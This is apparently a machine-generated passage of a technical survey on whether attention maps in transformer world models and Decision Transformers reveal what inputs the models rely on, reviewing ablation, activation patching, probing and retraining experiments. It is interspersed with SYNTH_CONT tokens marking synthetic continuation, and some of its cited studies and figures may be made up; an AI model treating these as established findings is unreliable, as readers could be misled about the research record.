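Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, how strongly the output would respond to a change in the input, from saliency, how much the actual input contributed. The gradient measures sensitivity, and the gradient times the input estimates saliency. If a past reward in Freeway is 0, the gradient with respect to that reward can be large, but the gradient times the reward is exactly 0. Reliance concerns what happens when the content changes, so the gradient alone is closer to what a reader of TWM's maps wants to know.

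Attribution methods have weaknesses too. Erasing a word can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the text is strange rather than because the word was important. Bastings and Filippova concede that one number per token explains a deep network only in a very narrow sense. Their argument is convincing for ranking inputs, but it does not rule out using attention weights to study what particular heads do, which they consider a legitimate goal.

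### Inputs that count against the prediction

An attention weight is never negative, so a map can't distinguish a token that supports the prediction from one that opposes it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. Their test has three steps:

1. Find the token with the largest weight in the explanation.
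2. Remove it, without retraining, and measure how much the model's confidence in its original prediction falls.
3. Count a violation if the sign is wrong, for example if the weight is positive but the confidence rises.

Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on text and on questions about images, averaging over three ways of removing a token. Some of the image models were transformers. When tokens were ranked by raw attention, removing the top token made the model more confident in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. In these cases, the map highlighted a token that counted against the answer. Such violations became more common as layers were added to the networks that did not use transformers.

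Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient reduced the violations to 2%, 3% and 6%. This product fills the gap between a token's weight and its effect. If g_i is the gradient of the predicted class's score f with respect to a head's output at position i, and y_j is token j's transformed value vector, then

α_ij × ∂f/∂α_ij = g_i · (α_ij y_j)

The right-hand side is the token's contribution to the head, measured in the direction the rest of the network responds to. In the earlier example with a state, an action and a reward, the predicted reward depended only on the second entry of the head's output, so g_i = (0, 1). The product is 0 for the state, 0.3 for the action and 0 for the reward, even though the reward token had the highest attention weight. The product uses a gradient, so it is exact only for small changes.

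A model can rely on a token that lowers its confidence, so a violation is not evidence against reliance. It does refute the usual reading, that the highlighted tokens are the reasons for the prediction. In Assault, the two high past rewards might lower the reward that TWM predicts, perhaps because the player can't hit a target again after destroying it. The published map would look the same whether these rewards raised or lowered the prediction.

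### Redundancy and compensation between heads

In one experiment on the language model GPT-2, attention points to the right word, but ablation has no clear effect. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three "name mover" heads that seem to copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *MURANO* and found that, from the last position, the three heads gave the right name an average of 0.812, 0.742 and 0.460 of their attention.

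Without retraining the model, the researchers first used activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a corrupted sentence and measured the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Patching the three name movers caused the largest drops in this difference. But when the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with their average over many sentences, again without retraining, the difference rose from 3.484 to 3.520.

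Bayat Makou and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but the two interventions differ in important ways. When patching, they held all other attention heads at their original outputs, so those heads couldn't respond to the change. They don't describe doing this when averaging. A corrupted output may also push the model towards the wrong name, whereas an average mostly removes information.

Two mechanisms can hide the importance of a head. With redundancy, several heads carry the same information and the rest of the network needs only one of them, so losing one head may have little effect even if the others don't change. With compensation, other components change their output when a head stops working.

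Compensation seems the more likely explanation. Apart from a final normalisation, the score in GPT-2 is the sum of contributions from all heads and feed-forward networks. If the three name movers contributed 1 each and everything else contributed 0.5, the total would be 3.5. Without the name movers it would be 0.5, unless other components made up the difference. Two heads in GPT-2's last layers normally lower the score of the right name. If they respond to what the name movers write, they would lower the score less once the name movers were removed. One could test this hypothesis by averaging out the three name movers while holding the later heads fixed.

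In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) show how much a head's role can depend on the other heads. They attached an adjustable gate to every attention head in four Llama 3 models and trained only the gates. A gate of 1 leaves the head's output unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. In one version, a small penalty pushed the gates towards 0. Heads whose gates stayed open despite the penalty count as helpful for the task.

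The helpful heads often differed across ten repetitions with different random seeds. On a set of grammar tasks, between 68% and 73% of heads were helpful in at least one repetition, but at most 1.5% were helpful in all ten. The helpful heads were more consistent on mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads were helpful every time. Nam and colleagues conclude that these models contain several small groups of heads that overlap little, and that each group is enough for the task.

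Ablating one head therefore can't settle whether a model relies on an input. If two heads in TWM read a past reward, removing one might not change the prediction, but altering the reward itself would affect what both heads read. Inputs can be redundant too. If the frames also show that a brick has disappeared, the model may predict correctly despite an altered reward, even though it normally uses both the frames and the reward.

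### The same model can agree and disagree

*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) tests attention in a detector of fake speech. The detector combines a large pretrained speech network with hand-designed features, which supply queries that attend to 13 layers of the network. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention computation, without retraining, and checked whether removing the layers with the highest attention weights increased errors the most.

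For replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of a real voice, the rank correlation was 0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech it was −0.28 (p = 0.35). Both figures are uncertain because there are only 13 layers, and the approximate 95% intervals are 0.1 to 0.9 and −0.7 to 0.3. The average map was very stable, with a rank correlation of 0.99 when Won resampled the recordings. A stable average map is therefore not evidence that attention tracks causal effect, and the same applies to TWM's maps averaged over many time steps.

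An experiment that removed the whole branch containing the attention layer suggests a likely explanation. Without the branch, the error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replay attacks but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech. The branch was therefore useful only for replay attacks, and attention can hardly identify what a branch contributes when it contributes nothing useful. However, this evidence comes from two conditions and one trained model, and the attention covers layers of a network rather than input tokens.

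Attention can also stay nearly the same while the outcome changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. In the situations where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The average map therefore does not show whether the model followed the instruction, although averaging over heads and layers could have hidden a difference in a few heads.

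### Choosing heads by their attention

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement in reasoning models. Qwen3 models can either think at length before answering or reply directly. A prompt that requests a direct reply ends with an empty thinking section of four tokens and is otherwise identical. The study measured how much attention each head gives these four tokens. About 90% of heads gave them less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads in each model gave them 10% or more.

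Without retraining the models, the researchers blocked attention to the four tokens in the 5% of heads that attended to them most. On a scale where 0 is the internal state of the direct mode and 1 is that of the thinking mode, this moved the three models' internal states by 0.78, 0.88 and 0.66. Blocking attention to the tokens in the same number of random heads moved them by at most 0.04. Most of the random heads gave the tokens almost no weight, so there was little attention to block, which makes the difference less impressive.

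A second experiment depends less on the attention weights. Zhu and colleagues had trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which moved their internal state towards the thinking mode. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the further-trained model into the original and ranked the heads by how much of this shift each reproduced. In all three model sizes, the top three heads were among the 5% that attended most to the empty section. Three heads chosen at random would include an average of 0.1 from that group. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one head reproduced 44% of the shift and gave the four tokens 25% of its attention.

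Attention weights were enough to identify the right group of heads, but not to order them correctly. In the same model, the second-ranked head had an effect of 26% with 8.6% of its attention on the tokens, while the third had an effect of 17% with 10.6%.

The choice of random controls can determine whether such a result looks convincing. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) studies a Qwen model that answers questions about images. Researchers often select heads in such models by how much the heads attend to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag selected 100 heads in each of 12 ways, varying the question, the collection of images and the positions whose attention they measured. They compared each set with random sets that matched its number of heads in each layer.

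They first forced the selected heads to attend to either the right part of the image or a wrong one, and measured how much more likely the right answer was with the right part. None of the 12 sets of heads did clearly better than its random controls. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with a single random set could have made almost any selection look good or bad. Two studies from the same year, by Gandikota and Bau and by Park and colleagues, each used only one random set.

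When Kadir and Sonntag instead stopped the selected heads from attending to the image, some sets had a larger effect than random sets. For two of them, selected by the attention from the words of a question such as "Find the truck", blocking attention to the image reduced the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more when the image showed the object than when it did not. The average effect of 250 random sets was close to zero, and none had as large an effect as either selected set. A comparison with random heads that had similar total attention to the image showed that total attention did not explain the result.

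The model produces its answer at the last position of the prompt, but none of the sets selected by the attention from that position beat all its random controls in this test. A likely reason is that information from the image moves to the question words in earlier layers, and from them to the last position. In TWM, the equivalent of the last position is the current action. A researcher who plots only the attention weights from that position could miss the heads that first move information about past rewards to other positions.

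### When weight and effect agree

Agreement is more likely when a prediction depends on a few tokens whose information the model can't find elsewhere. The empty thinking section in Qwen3 is one example. The hospital records in Jain and Wallace's experiments are another, because a few words show that a patient has diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights for these patients changed the predictions a lot, and alternative weights that preserved the prediction were hard to find. For patients without diabetes, no particular word provides the evidence, and alternative weights were easy to find. The rank correlation between attention and gradients doesn't reflect this difference. It was 0.38 with diabetes and 0.47 without, probably because most of the roughly 1,900 words in a record are irrelevant and their ranking largely determines the correlation.

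In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) built classification tasks in which the answer depends on only one small segment of the input. Some trained models were accurate even though their attention did not identify the segment. Training methods that encourage sparse attention, which puts most of the weight on a few items, helped attention identify it.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how much the tokens have mixed before the head reads them, and on whether the measure includes the value vectors and the direction of the effect. The Assault map is a difficult case by these standards. The frames may already contain what the past rewards reveal, ten layers mix the tokens, and rollout ignores both value vectors and direction. *Key-to-Door* is a better case in one respect. If the later rooms don't show whether the agent has the key, the model can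 get this information only from earlier steps, though it may get it from the tokens of the empty room.

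## Training without an input or with a shorter history

Chen and colleagues trained several models on Key-to-Door, where reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key. The training data were 10,000 recorded episodes of random play. The Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of episodes, and an imitation model without return-to-go tokens succeeded in 1.6%. When trained only on the successful recordings, the imitation model succeeded in 95.1% of episodes. On this task, imitation therefore needed returns as an input only when the training data included unsuccessful episodes.

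Retraining without an input measures whether that input is needed when the others remain available. The new model can learn to use substitutes, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the original model ignored the input. A lower score is more informative. If a trained world model ignored the content of its reward tokens, replacing every reward with a constant would leave its predictions unchanged, so an equally good model without reward information would exist. If a model trained without rewards does worse, then either the original model relies on rewards or the retraining failed to find an equally good model that doesn't.

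Rewards may help a network learn useful features early in training even if it no longer relies on them at the end. Reward tokens also give the network extra positions to store intermediate results, whatever values they contain. A good control would be a third model whose reward tokens always contain 0. It would have the same number of tokens as the original but no reward information.

### TWM without reward tokens

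Robine and colleagues retrained TWM without reward tokens, which shortened its input from 47 tokens to 32. Their text mentions three games, but their learning curves cover eight: Bank Heist, Boxing, Breakout, Crazy Climber, Gopher, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert. The curves show the agent's score over 100,000 steps of real play, scaled so that random play is 0 and human play is 1. The agent scored clearly higher with reward tokens in some games and about the same in others. Robine and colleagues suggest that reward tokens made little difference in those other games probably because the world model can predict correctly from latent states and actions alone.

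This is much better evidence that past rewards can be useful to a world model than the Assault map is. But it can't confirm the interpretation of that map, because Assault is not among the eight games. Bank Heist is the only game with both a published attention map and a version without rewards, and its average map shows attention to recent states, actions and rewards alike. Testing whether attention to rewards predicts how much a model depends on them would require comparing the two across many games.

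The agent's score is also a very indirect measure of the world model's predictions. TWM's policy takes only the current latent state as input, not the reward tokens. Removing these tokens changes the world model's predictions, and so the imagined games in which the policy trains. This changes how the agent plays, and so what new data the world model receives. A small prediction error could grow along this chain or have no effect on the score. Removing reward tokens may even help, because a wrongly predicted reward can no longer distort later predictions. The curves show only the net effect. Comparing the world model's prediction loss with and without reward tokens would have been more direct. Robine and colleagues also compared this loss in another experiment, on how to sample the training data.

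Results can also depend on when in training the score is measured. In the main experiments, TWM's average score in Hero was 9,404 after 75,000 steps but 7,254 after 100,000, and in Alien it fell from 777 to 675. In Pong, the full model averaged 18.8 out of a possible 21 points, so there is little room for reward tokens to improve the score.

### TWM with four steps of history

Robine and colleagues also trained TWM with a history of 4 steps instead of 16, and scores fell. They conclude that steps further in the past are important. The shorter history leaves 11 input tokens and removes old states, actions and rewards together, so the drop in scores doesn't show which of them were useful.

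It is unclear why the model would need more than four steps. Each observation stacks four frames, so four steps cover seven different frames, or about half a second of play, which is enough to show how fast a ball is moving. Sixteen steps cover nineteen frames, or a little over a second. The longer history might restore details that the encoder dropped from a single latent state, or show objects that have briefly disappeared from view.

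The effect of a shorter history may also come from having fewer predictions to learn from. TWM trains on sequences as long as its history and learns from a prediction at every step. If the number of sequences per update stays the same, a model with 4 steps learns from a quarter as many predictions as a model with 16. One could test this by training on sequences of 16 steps but letting each position attend only to the last 4.

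In another experiment, Robine and colleagues gave the policy the transformer's output as well as the latent state. Final scores were lower in some games, even though the policy had more information. They suspect that the policy couldn't keep up with an input whose meaning kept changing during training. Comparing retrained models therefore measures both what an input contains and how easily a model learns from it.

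### Are past returns redundant?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that the Decision Transformer needs only the latest return-to-go. They first note that successive returns differ by a reward, so the returns in the model's window contain the same information as the latest one, R̂_t, plus the past rewards. The latest return specifies how well the model should play from now on, while the past rewards concern only what has already happened.

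The second step uses the belief state, the probability b(s) that the agent should assign to each possible state s, given its history. After an action a and a new observation o, the probability of a new state s′ becomes

b_new(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here T is the probability of moving from s to s′, and O is the probability of observing o in s′. Optimal decisions depend on the history only through the belief state. Since no reward appears in the formula, Wang and colleagues conclude that past rewards are redundant.

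The conclusion holds if the observations already contain everything that a reward could reveal, but the formula assumes this rather than proving it. If the agent also learns from rewards, the sum gains another factor:

b_new(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ_s P(r | s, a) T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Suppose an agent fires off-screen, where an enemy is hiding with probability 50%, and a hit earns a point. If the screen never shows the hit, the first formula leaves the probability that the enemy was there at 50%, while the second raises it to 100% after a reward of 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge such cases and add that rewards can help a network learn even when they are redundant, for example if two states look almost the same but earn very different rewards. In either case, they would make the reward part of the observation instead of giving it its own token.

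The argument is convincing for the simulated robots in the main experiments, because the state already includes velocities and past rewards add little or nothing. But by the same reasoning, past states and actions are redundant too.

### The Decoupled Decision Transformer

The model that Wang and colleagues propose, the Decoupled Decision Transformer (DDT), gives the transformer only states and actions. This reduces the input from three tokens per step to two, and the number of token pairs for attention by more than half. The latest return enters after the transformer, just before the model outputs an action. If x is the transformer's output vector at the current position, DDT computes

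γ(R̂_t) ⊙ (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + β(R̂_t)

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A single linear layer turns the return into the scaling factors γ and the shifts β. The return can therefore make some entries of the vector larger and others smaller.

An attention map of DDT can't show how the model uses the return, because the return is not a token. For a given history, the attention weights are the same whether the user requests a high return or a low one. The return can still change the action by a route that bypasses attention, so a lack of attention to the return doesn't show that the action is independent of it.

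Wang and colleagues compare attention maps to explain why DDT plays better than the Decision Transformer. The maps come from the hopper and the halfcheetah, another running robot, and are averaged over the first 1,000 steps of play. The Decision Transformer's attention is scattered over the past, while DDT's is concentrated near the diagonal, so each position attends mostly to recent ones. They regard the diagonal pattern as closer to the ideal because only the latest state matters in these tasks. They infer that the model can allocate its attention more efficiently without the redundant returns.

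### The masked variant

The comparison also includes a simpler way to remove old returns. The masked variant is a Decision Transformer that keeps its return tokens but masks all except the latest. It was presumably trained with this mask, like the other models in the comparison. Scores in the table are scaled so that 100 is an expert's score. "Medium" data come from a mediocre player, "replay" data come from an agent's whole training up to the mediocre player's level, and "expert" data are half mediocre and half expert.

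| Robot and data | Decision Transformer | Masked variant | DDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
| Walker, replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| Halfcheetah, replay | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
| Walker, medium | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 106.8 | 107.7 | 111.1 |
| Walker, expert | 108.6 | 107.9 | 109.5 |
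| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |

Masking the old returns changed the scores by −0.7 to +1.5 points, with an average gain of 0.4. DDT gained 7.7 points on average, and 31.1 on hopper with medium data. Masking therefore accounts for only about 5% of DDT's average improvement.

This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that old returns scatter the model's attention and that scattered attention lowers the score. Wang and colleagues don't show an attention map for the masked variant. If its attention is still scattered, direct attention to old returns didn't cause the scattering, and if its attention is concentrated near the diagonal, concentrated attention isn't enough to raise the score.

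Masking old returns may not remove their information. If each state token can attend to the return of its own step, a later position can still recover that return from the state token in the next layer. Old returns might therefore still interfere, although no later position attends to them directly. One could defend the explanation this way, but it would no longer be about wasted attention weight. It also wouldn't explain why the old states and actions, which are just as redundant and make up two thirds of the redundant tokens, do so little harm in DDT.

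The way the return enters the model is a more likely cause. When the researchers replaced the single linear layer in the new module with two layers, the score on hopper with medium data fell from 99.4 to 90.3. The transformer's input was the same in both versions, yet this difference is six times the largest effect of masking. Perhaps the Decision Transformer responds too weakly to a return that is only one token among many. The evidence for this is mixed, because Chen and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer's actual returns followed the requested ones almost perfectly with walker replay data, one of the tasks where DDT gained most.

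A fourth model could separate the two changes by using the new module for the latest return while keeping the old returns as tokens. If it did as well as DDT, the old returns would be harmless and the improvement would come from the module.

Wang and colleagues also trained the three existing models on the puzzle game 2048, where each scored 0.93. The only reward in this version comes when the player creates a tile of 128, so the return-to-go stays the same until then and the old returns just repeat the latest one. Equal scores are therefore to be expected, and they are little evidence about games that give rewards along the way.

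### One step of history in Atari

Chen and colleagues tested a much more drastic change by giving a Decision Transformer only the current step instead of the last 30 (50 in Pong). The table compares both versions with a model that keeps the history but has no return-to-go tokens. A score of 100 equals a professional player's score, and the ranges show the spread over three training runs.

| Game | Full model | No returns-to-go | One step only |
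|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 268 ± 98 | 139 ± 62 | 74 ± 10 |
| Qbert | 15 ± 11 | 17 ± 15 | 14 ± 11 |
| Pong | 106 ± 8 | 85 ± 20 | 2.5 ± 0.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |

Removing the history hurt performance more than removing the returns, except in Qbert, where neither change made a clear difference. Removing the history had a very large effect in Pong. Losing track of the ball's direction can't explain this, because each observation already stacks several frames.

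Pong doesn't require a long history either. TWM's policy takes only the current latent state as input and beats the human average of 14.6 points. The Decision Transformer's need for history must therefore be related to how it learns. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the model identify which policy generated the actions. Its training data come from an agent that was still learning, so they mix the play of many versions of that agent. With a history, the transformer can recognise a good version and continue to play like it, whereas with a single frame it may imitate an average of good and bad players.

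This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. As in TWM, a shorter history could also mean fewer predictions per training sequence, here one instead of 30 or 50. If the explanation is right, training both models on recordings of a single fixed player should mostly remove the advantage of a long history in Pong.

A similar advantage could produce misleading attention maps. A policy model might attend to old actions in Pong because they help it estimate the player's skill, and a reader might mistakenly assume that these actions still affect the ball.

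### Tasks with a known memory length

In Atari, nobody knows exactly how much history a model needs. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, therefore built tasks in which the answer follows from the design. They define a task's reward memory length as the smallest n for which the last n observations predict the next reward as well as the full history does:

E[r_t | last n observations and actions, a_t] = E[r_t | full history, a_t]

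The transition memory length is the number of recent observations needed to predict the next one. They prove that some optimal policy needs no more memory than the larger of this and the reward memory length. Roughly, if the last n observations are enough to predict rewards and observations, they are also enough to choose the best action.

An optimal policy may need much less history than a model that predicts reward. In Key-to-Door, the reward at the door depends on whether the agent picked up the key in the first room, so the reward memory length is the whole episode. A dynamics model that predicts the reward has to remember the key. But the best action in the last room is to walk to the door with or without the key, so a policy needs only a short memory. A return-predicting model's attention to the key is therefore not evidence that the policy needs to remember it.

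Memory is different from credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action led to a reward. Ni and colleagues define the credit assignment length as the number of steps until the best action has earned strictly more reward than any worse one. They separate the two abilities with a pair of mazes:

- In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees at the start whether the goal is up or down. It then walks along a corridor and must turn the right way at the end. It has to remember the first observation for the whole episode, but it is penalised immediately if it falls behind in the corridor, so the credit assignment length is 1.
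- In the Active T-Maze, the information about the goal is one step to the left of the start. The agent must first walk away from the goal to get it, and this step pays off only at the end of the episode. Both lengths are therefore as long as the episode.

A policy without memory can get a return of at most 0.5 in either maze, compared with 1 for an optimal policy. In the Passive T-Maze, agents with a transformer reached the optimum even with episodes of 1,500 steps. Agents with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, began to fail at 250. In the Active T-Maze, both failed at 250. This points to a failure of credit assignment rather than of memory or exploration, since the transformer had already remembered the goal for much longer and the agents did reach the end of the corridor. Transformers did improve credit assignment at lengths of around 100, and a second layer helped there, but four layers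 were no better than two.

A successful agent in the Passive T-Maze must use the first observation, because only that observation shows where the goal is. The best transformer had only one layer, so no other token could have picked up this information before the last position read it, and some head must get it directly from the first token. This is therefore a rare case where we can work out what a correct explanation based on attention must include. A method for drawing attention maps would be wrong if it didn't highlight the first token, though that token's raw weight could still be quite small if its value vector is long.

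Recall over 1,500 steps also depends on how easy the task is to learn. In a version with images, the agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while and must then choose the square with the same colour. With long delays, the transformer agents chose correctly about a third of the time, which is roughly what guessing among the three squares would achieve. They collected many more apples than the LSTM agents, so comparing total rewards could have suggested that they had better long-term memory.

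Ni and colleagues say that Atari games require little memory because the observations nearly reveal the full state. This is consistent with the lower scores of TWM and the Decision Transformer with short histories, because Ni and colleagues define memory requirements by what an ideal agent would need, while the retraining experiments measure what helps a particular model learn from limited data.

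### Giving attention heads a preferred time span

Designers can also keep the whole history and steer the model's attention towards certain parts of it. *Learning to Focus* (De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek, 2025) does this with UniZero, an agent that uses a transformer as its dynamics model and plans by searching through possible futures. The transformer's input includes latent states and actions but not past rewards. The paper argues that standard attention at first treats all past tokens as equally relevant, which makes it hard for a model with little data to find the few that matter.

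In one version, each head learns a span and can't attend to anything older. In another, each head has a preferred distance μ and a width σ, and the attention score becomes

score_ij − (i − j − μ)² / (2σ²)

All heads start with μ = 6 and σ = 1, so a token six positions back keeps its original score. Before the softmax divides by the total, the bias multiplies the weight of a token five or seven positions back by 0.61, that of a token three positions back by 0.011, and that of the current token by almost zero. It is called a Gaussian prior because these factors follow a bell curve. Training can change both μ and σ.

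De Dios Allegue and colleagues trained each version separately on 26 Atari games, with five runs per game. The Gaussian prior raised the mean score from 0.13 to 0.23, on the scale where 1 is human play. Learned spans lowered it to 0.095, and the two together lowered it to 0.00. They conclude that a hard cut-off often removes useful information, while a smooth prior adapts to each game. However, the baseline was weak compared with TWM, which reached a mean of 0.96 on the same benchmark, and a prior that helps a weak model may not help a stronger one.

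The result shows that the distribution of attention can affect how well a dynamics model learns, but it is weaker evidence that the heads learned to attend to the right moments in the past. In Pong, the preferred distances stayed close to 6 during training, and the researchers write that the learned parameters match the game's true time span. But 6 was also the starting value, so the match may be due to initialization rather than learning.

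Changing the heads' starting distance made little difference. In Pong, the average score was −6.9 with a starting distance of 2, −7.9 with 6 and −10.5 with 10, with standard errors of 1 to 2 points. All three were better than the unmodified model's −14.5. The starting width mattered more. With σ = 3 instead of 1, the score fell to −15.1. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from starting training with a narrow focus, regardless of its position.

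An attention map of this model would probably show a bright band about six positions back, which a reader could easily mistake for something the model had learned about Pong. If the heads in the runs that started at 2 and 10 had also moved to about 6, that would be good evidence that this distance is useful for predicting the game.

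## Changing inputs and activations in trained game models

To test whether a trained model relies on an input, researchers keep its weights fixed, change an input or activation, and measure how its prediction changes. Retraining without the input only shows whether a new model can do without it.

### What each intervention isolates

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a token is to replace it. If a researcher changes a past reward in TWM from 1 to 0 and recomputes everything after it, any change in the prediction comes from the content of that token, whichever heads and layers carried it. The replacement should be a value that could have appeared in training. In TWM, a vector of zeros is not the same as a reward of 0 and almost certainly matches no reward, so the prediction may change because the input is unfamiliar.

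A researcher can block attention to a token without changing its content by setting its attention score to −∞ for chosen heads and positions, as the causal mask does. If the researcher blocks only the last position from attending to the token, the model can still use copies of the token's information at other positions. Blocking also shifts the token's attention weight to the remaining tokens, which can ruin the prediction if the token is an attention sink.

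Activation patching shows where in the network the information is. It requires two inputs that differ in one respect, such as two Breakout histories with the ball in different places. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) defines the effect of patching layer ℓ as

effect(ℓ) = M(corrupted run with the clean activation at ℓ) − M(corrupted run)

where M is a number computed from the output, such as the score for moving left. Every layer and position needs its own pass through the network. Both activations come from real inputs, but the mixture may be one that no input would produce, for example if one position holds a ball on the left and another holds the same ball on the right.

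The results also depend on how researchers construct the two inputs, how much of the network they patch at once and what they measure, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) points out. For this reason, *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess model, applies six interventions of increasing severity rather than relying on one.

Patching experiments also need a baseline without the patch. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested whether patching activations between two minimally different boards would make a game-playing language model play the best move for the other board. In 10 of the 100 pairs tested, the model already played that move by mistake without any patch.

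A fourth method starts from a linear probe, which reads a quantity such as ball position from a hidden vector h as w·h + b. To test whether the network responds to this information, the researcher adds a multiple of w to h, which changes the probe's reading, and checks whether the model's prediction also changes. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, a probe could read information about the turn from the middle layers, but shifting the activations along that direction did not by itself determine the move. A large shift can also push h outside the range that later layers learned to handle.

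Finally, a researcher can edit the game state and let the game draw the new frame. The image then looks natural, and the researcher tests the effect of the ball itself rather than of a token that covers it. However, this method can't separate inputs that the game changes together. For example, putting a brick back changes the frame, the score and the record of past rewards.

### Probes and shifts in IRIS and DIAMOND

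Zhang used several of these methods on trained copies of IRIS and DIAMOND, a world model that predicts frames by diffusion. The probes estimated object positions in Breakout and Pong from 10,000 frames per game. The table gives R² for Breakout at each model's best layer. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is as good as always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

| Source and type of probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
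|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, small network | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, small network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The paddle and the score can be read just as easily from raw pixels, so these two columns are weak evidence of what the models have learned. The ball is better evidence, because probes for it failed on raw pixels, on an untrained network and with shuffled labels, but did fairly well on both trained models. In Pong, linear probes reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. However, the transformer in IRIS contributed little. In Breakout, the encoder's output already gave 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the best transformer layer added only 0.02.

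Zhang then shifted the hidden vectors in layer 5 of IRIS by a distance α along each probe's direction. Zhang measured the effect as KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The size of the shift and the divergence had a correlation of at least 0.96 for every quantity, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

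One would expect a correlation this high from almost any direction, even a random one, as long as the network responds to it at all. The divergence is zero without a shift and can't be negative, so for small shifts it grows roughly with α². If the shift sizes are evenly spaced from 0 to some maximum, the correlation between α and α² is √(15/16), or about 0.97. With only five sizes, it is 0.96. Zhang reports controls for the probes but no shifts in random directions. It would be useful to compare the sizes of the effects rather than their correlations.

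At α = 40, shifting activations along the paddle probe's direction produced a divergence of 0.033, compared with 0.002 for the ball. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. But a shift of α changes a probe's reading by α‖w‖, so the same α can move the paddle and ball readings by different distances on the screen. The divergence also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved the right way. A more convincing test would shift the ball's reading by ten pixels and check whether the ball in the next predicted frame moves by the same amount in the same direction.

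### Attention and token ablation in IRIS

Zhang computed the entropy of the attention weights for each of the 40 attention heads in IRIS, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. The entropies were between 1.0 and 1.75 nats, equivalent to uniform attention over 2.7 to 5.8 tokens. The four most selective heads concentrated on different parts of the screen.

Zhang gives the maximum possible entropy as 2.83 nats. This equals ln 17, which suggests that the model's context held only 17 tokens, one frame and one action. If so, the analysis provides no evidence about how IRIS uses earlier time steps. The maximum also applies only to the last position, because the causal mask lets earlier positions attend to fewer tokens. If Zhang averaged over all 17 positions, uniform attention would have a mean entropy of 1.97 nats, and a head at 1.75 would be barely selective.

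In the token ablation, Zhang replaced tokens with a vector of zeros, an average vector or a random token from the vocabulary. The 16 frame tokens ranked almost identically under all three replacements, with rank correlations of 0.93 between zeros and averages and above 0.99 between zeros and random tokens. Replacing the most important token, which covers the score and some bricks in the top left corner, produced a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens.

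The agreement shows that the ranking doesn't depend on a particular replacement, but all three replacements are unnatural. For example, a random token might put a piece of the paddle among the bricks. A token from the same place in another real frame would be a fairer replacement.

The corner token is the first in the sequence, where language models usually have their attention sink. Its importance in IRIS may come from this position rather than from the score or the bricks. Random tokens had much the same effect as zeros, which is some evidence against this explanation if the sink depends on position alone. Showing the model two frames and replacing the corner token of the second would be a simple check.

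Zhang also reports a correlation of about 0.56 between a token's effect and its distance from the ball in Breakout (0.13 in Pong). Taken literally, this means that tokens farther from the ball tended to have larger effects. That fits the result for the corner but not the idea that the model depends mainly on tokens containing moving objects.

The study includes an attention map and an ablation map on the same 4 × 4 grid but doesn't compare them token by token. One rank correlation per head would have been enough to test whether attention indicates reliance in this world model. This would not answer the question about past rewards, though, because IRIS has no reward tokens.

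### Readable states and wrong predictions

Probes can be accurate even when a world model predicts badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with CartPole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. They gave a planner the true simulator as its model and added noise to the simulator's transitions. The probes' R² stayed at 1 while the planner's reward fell.

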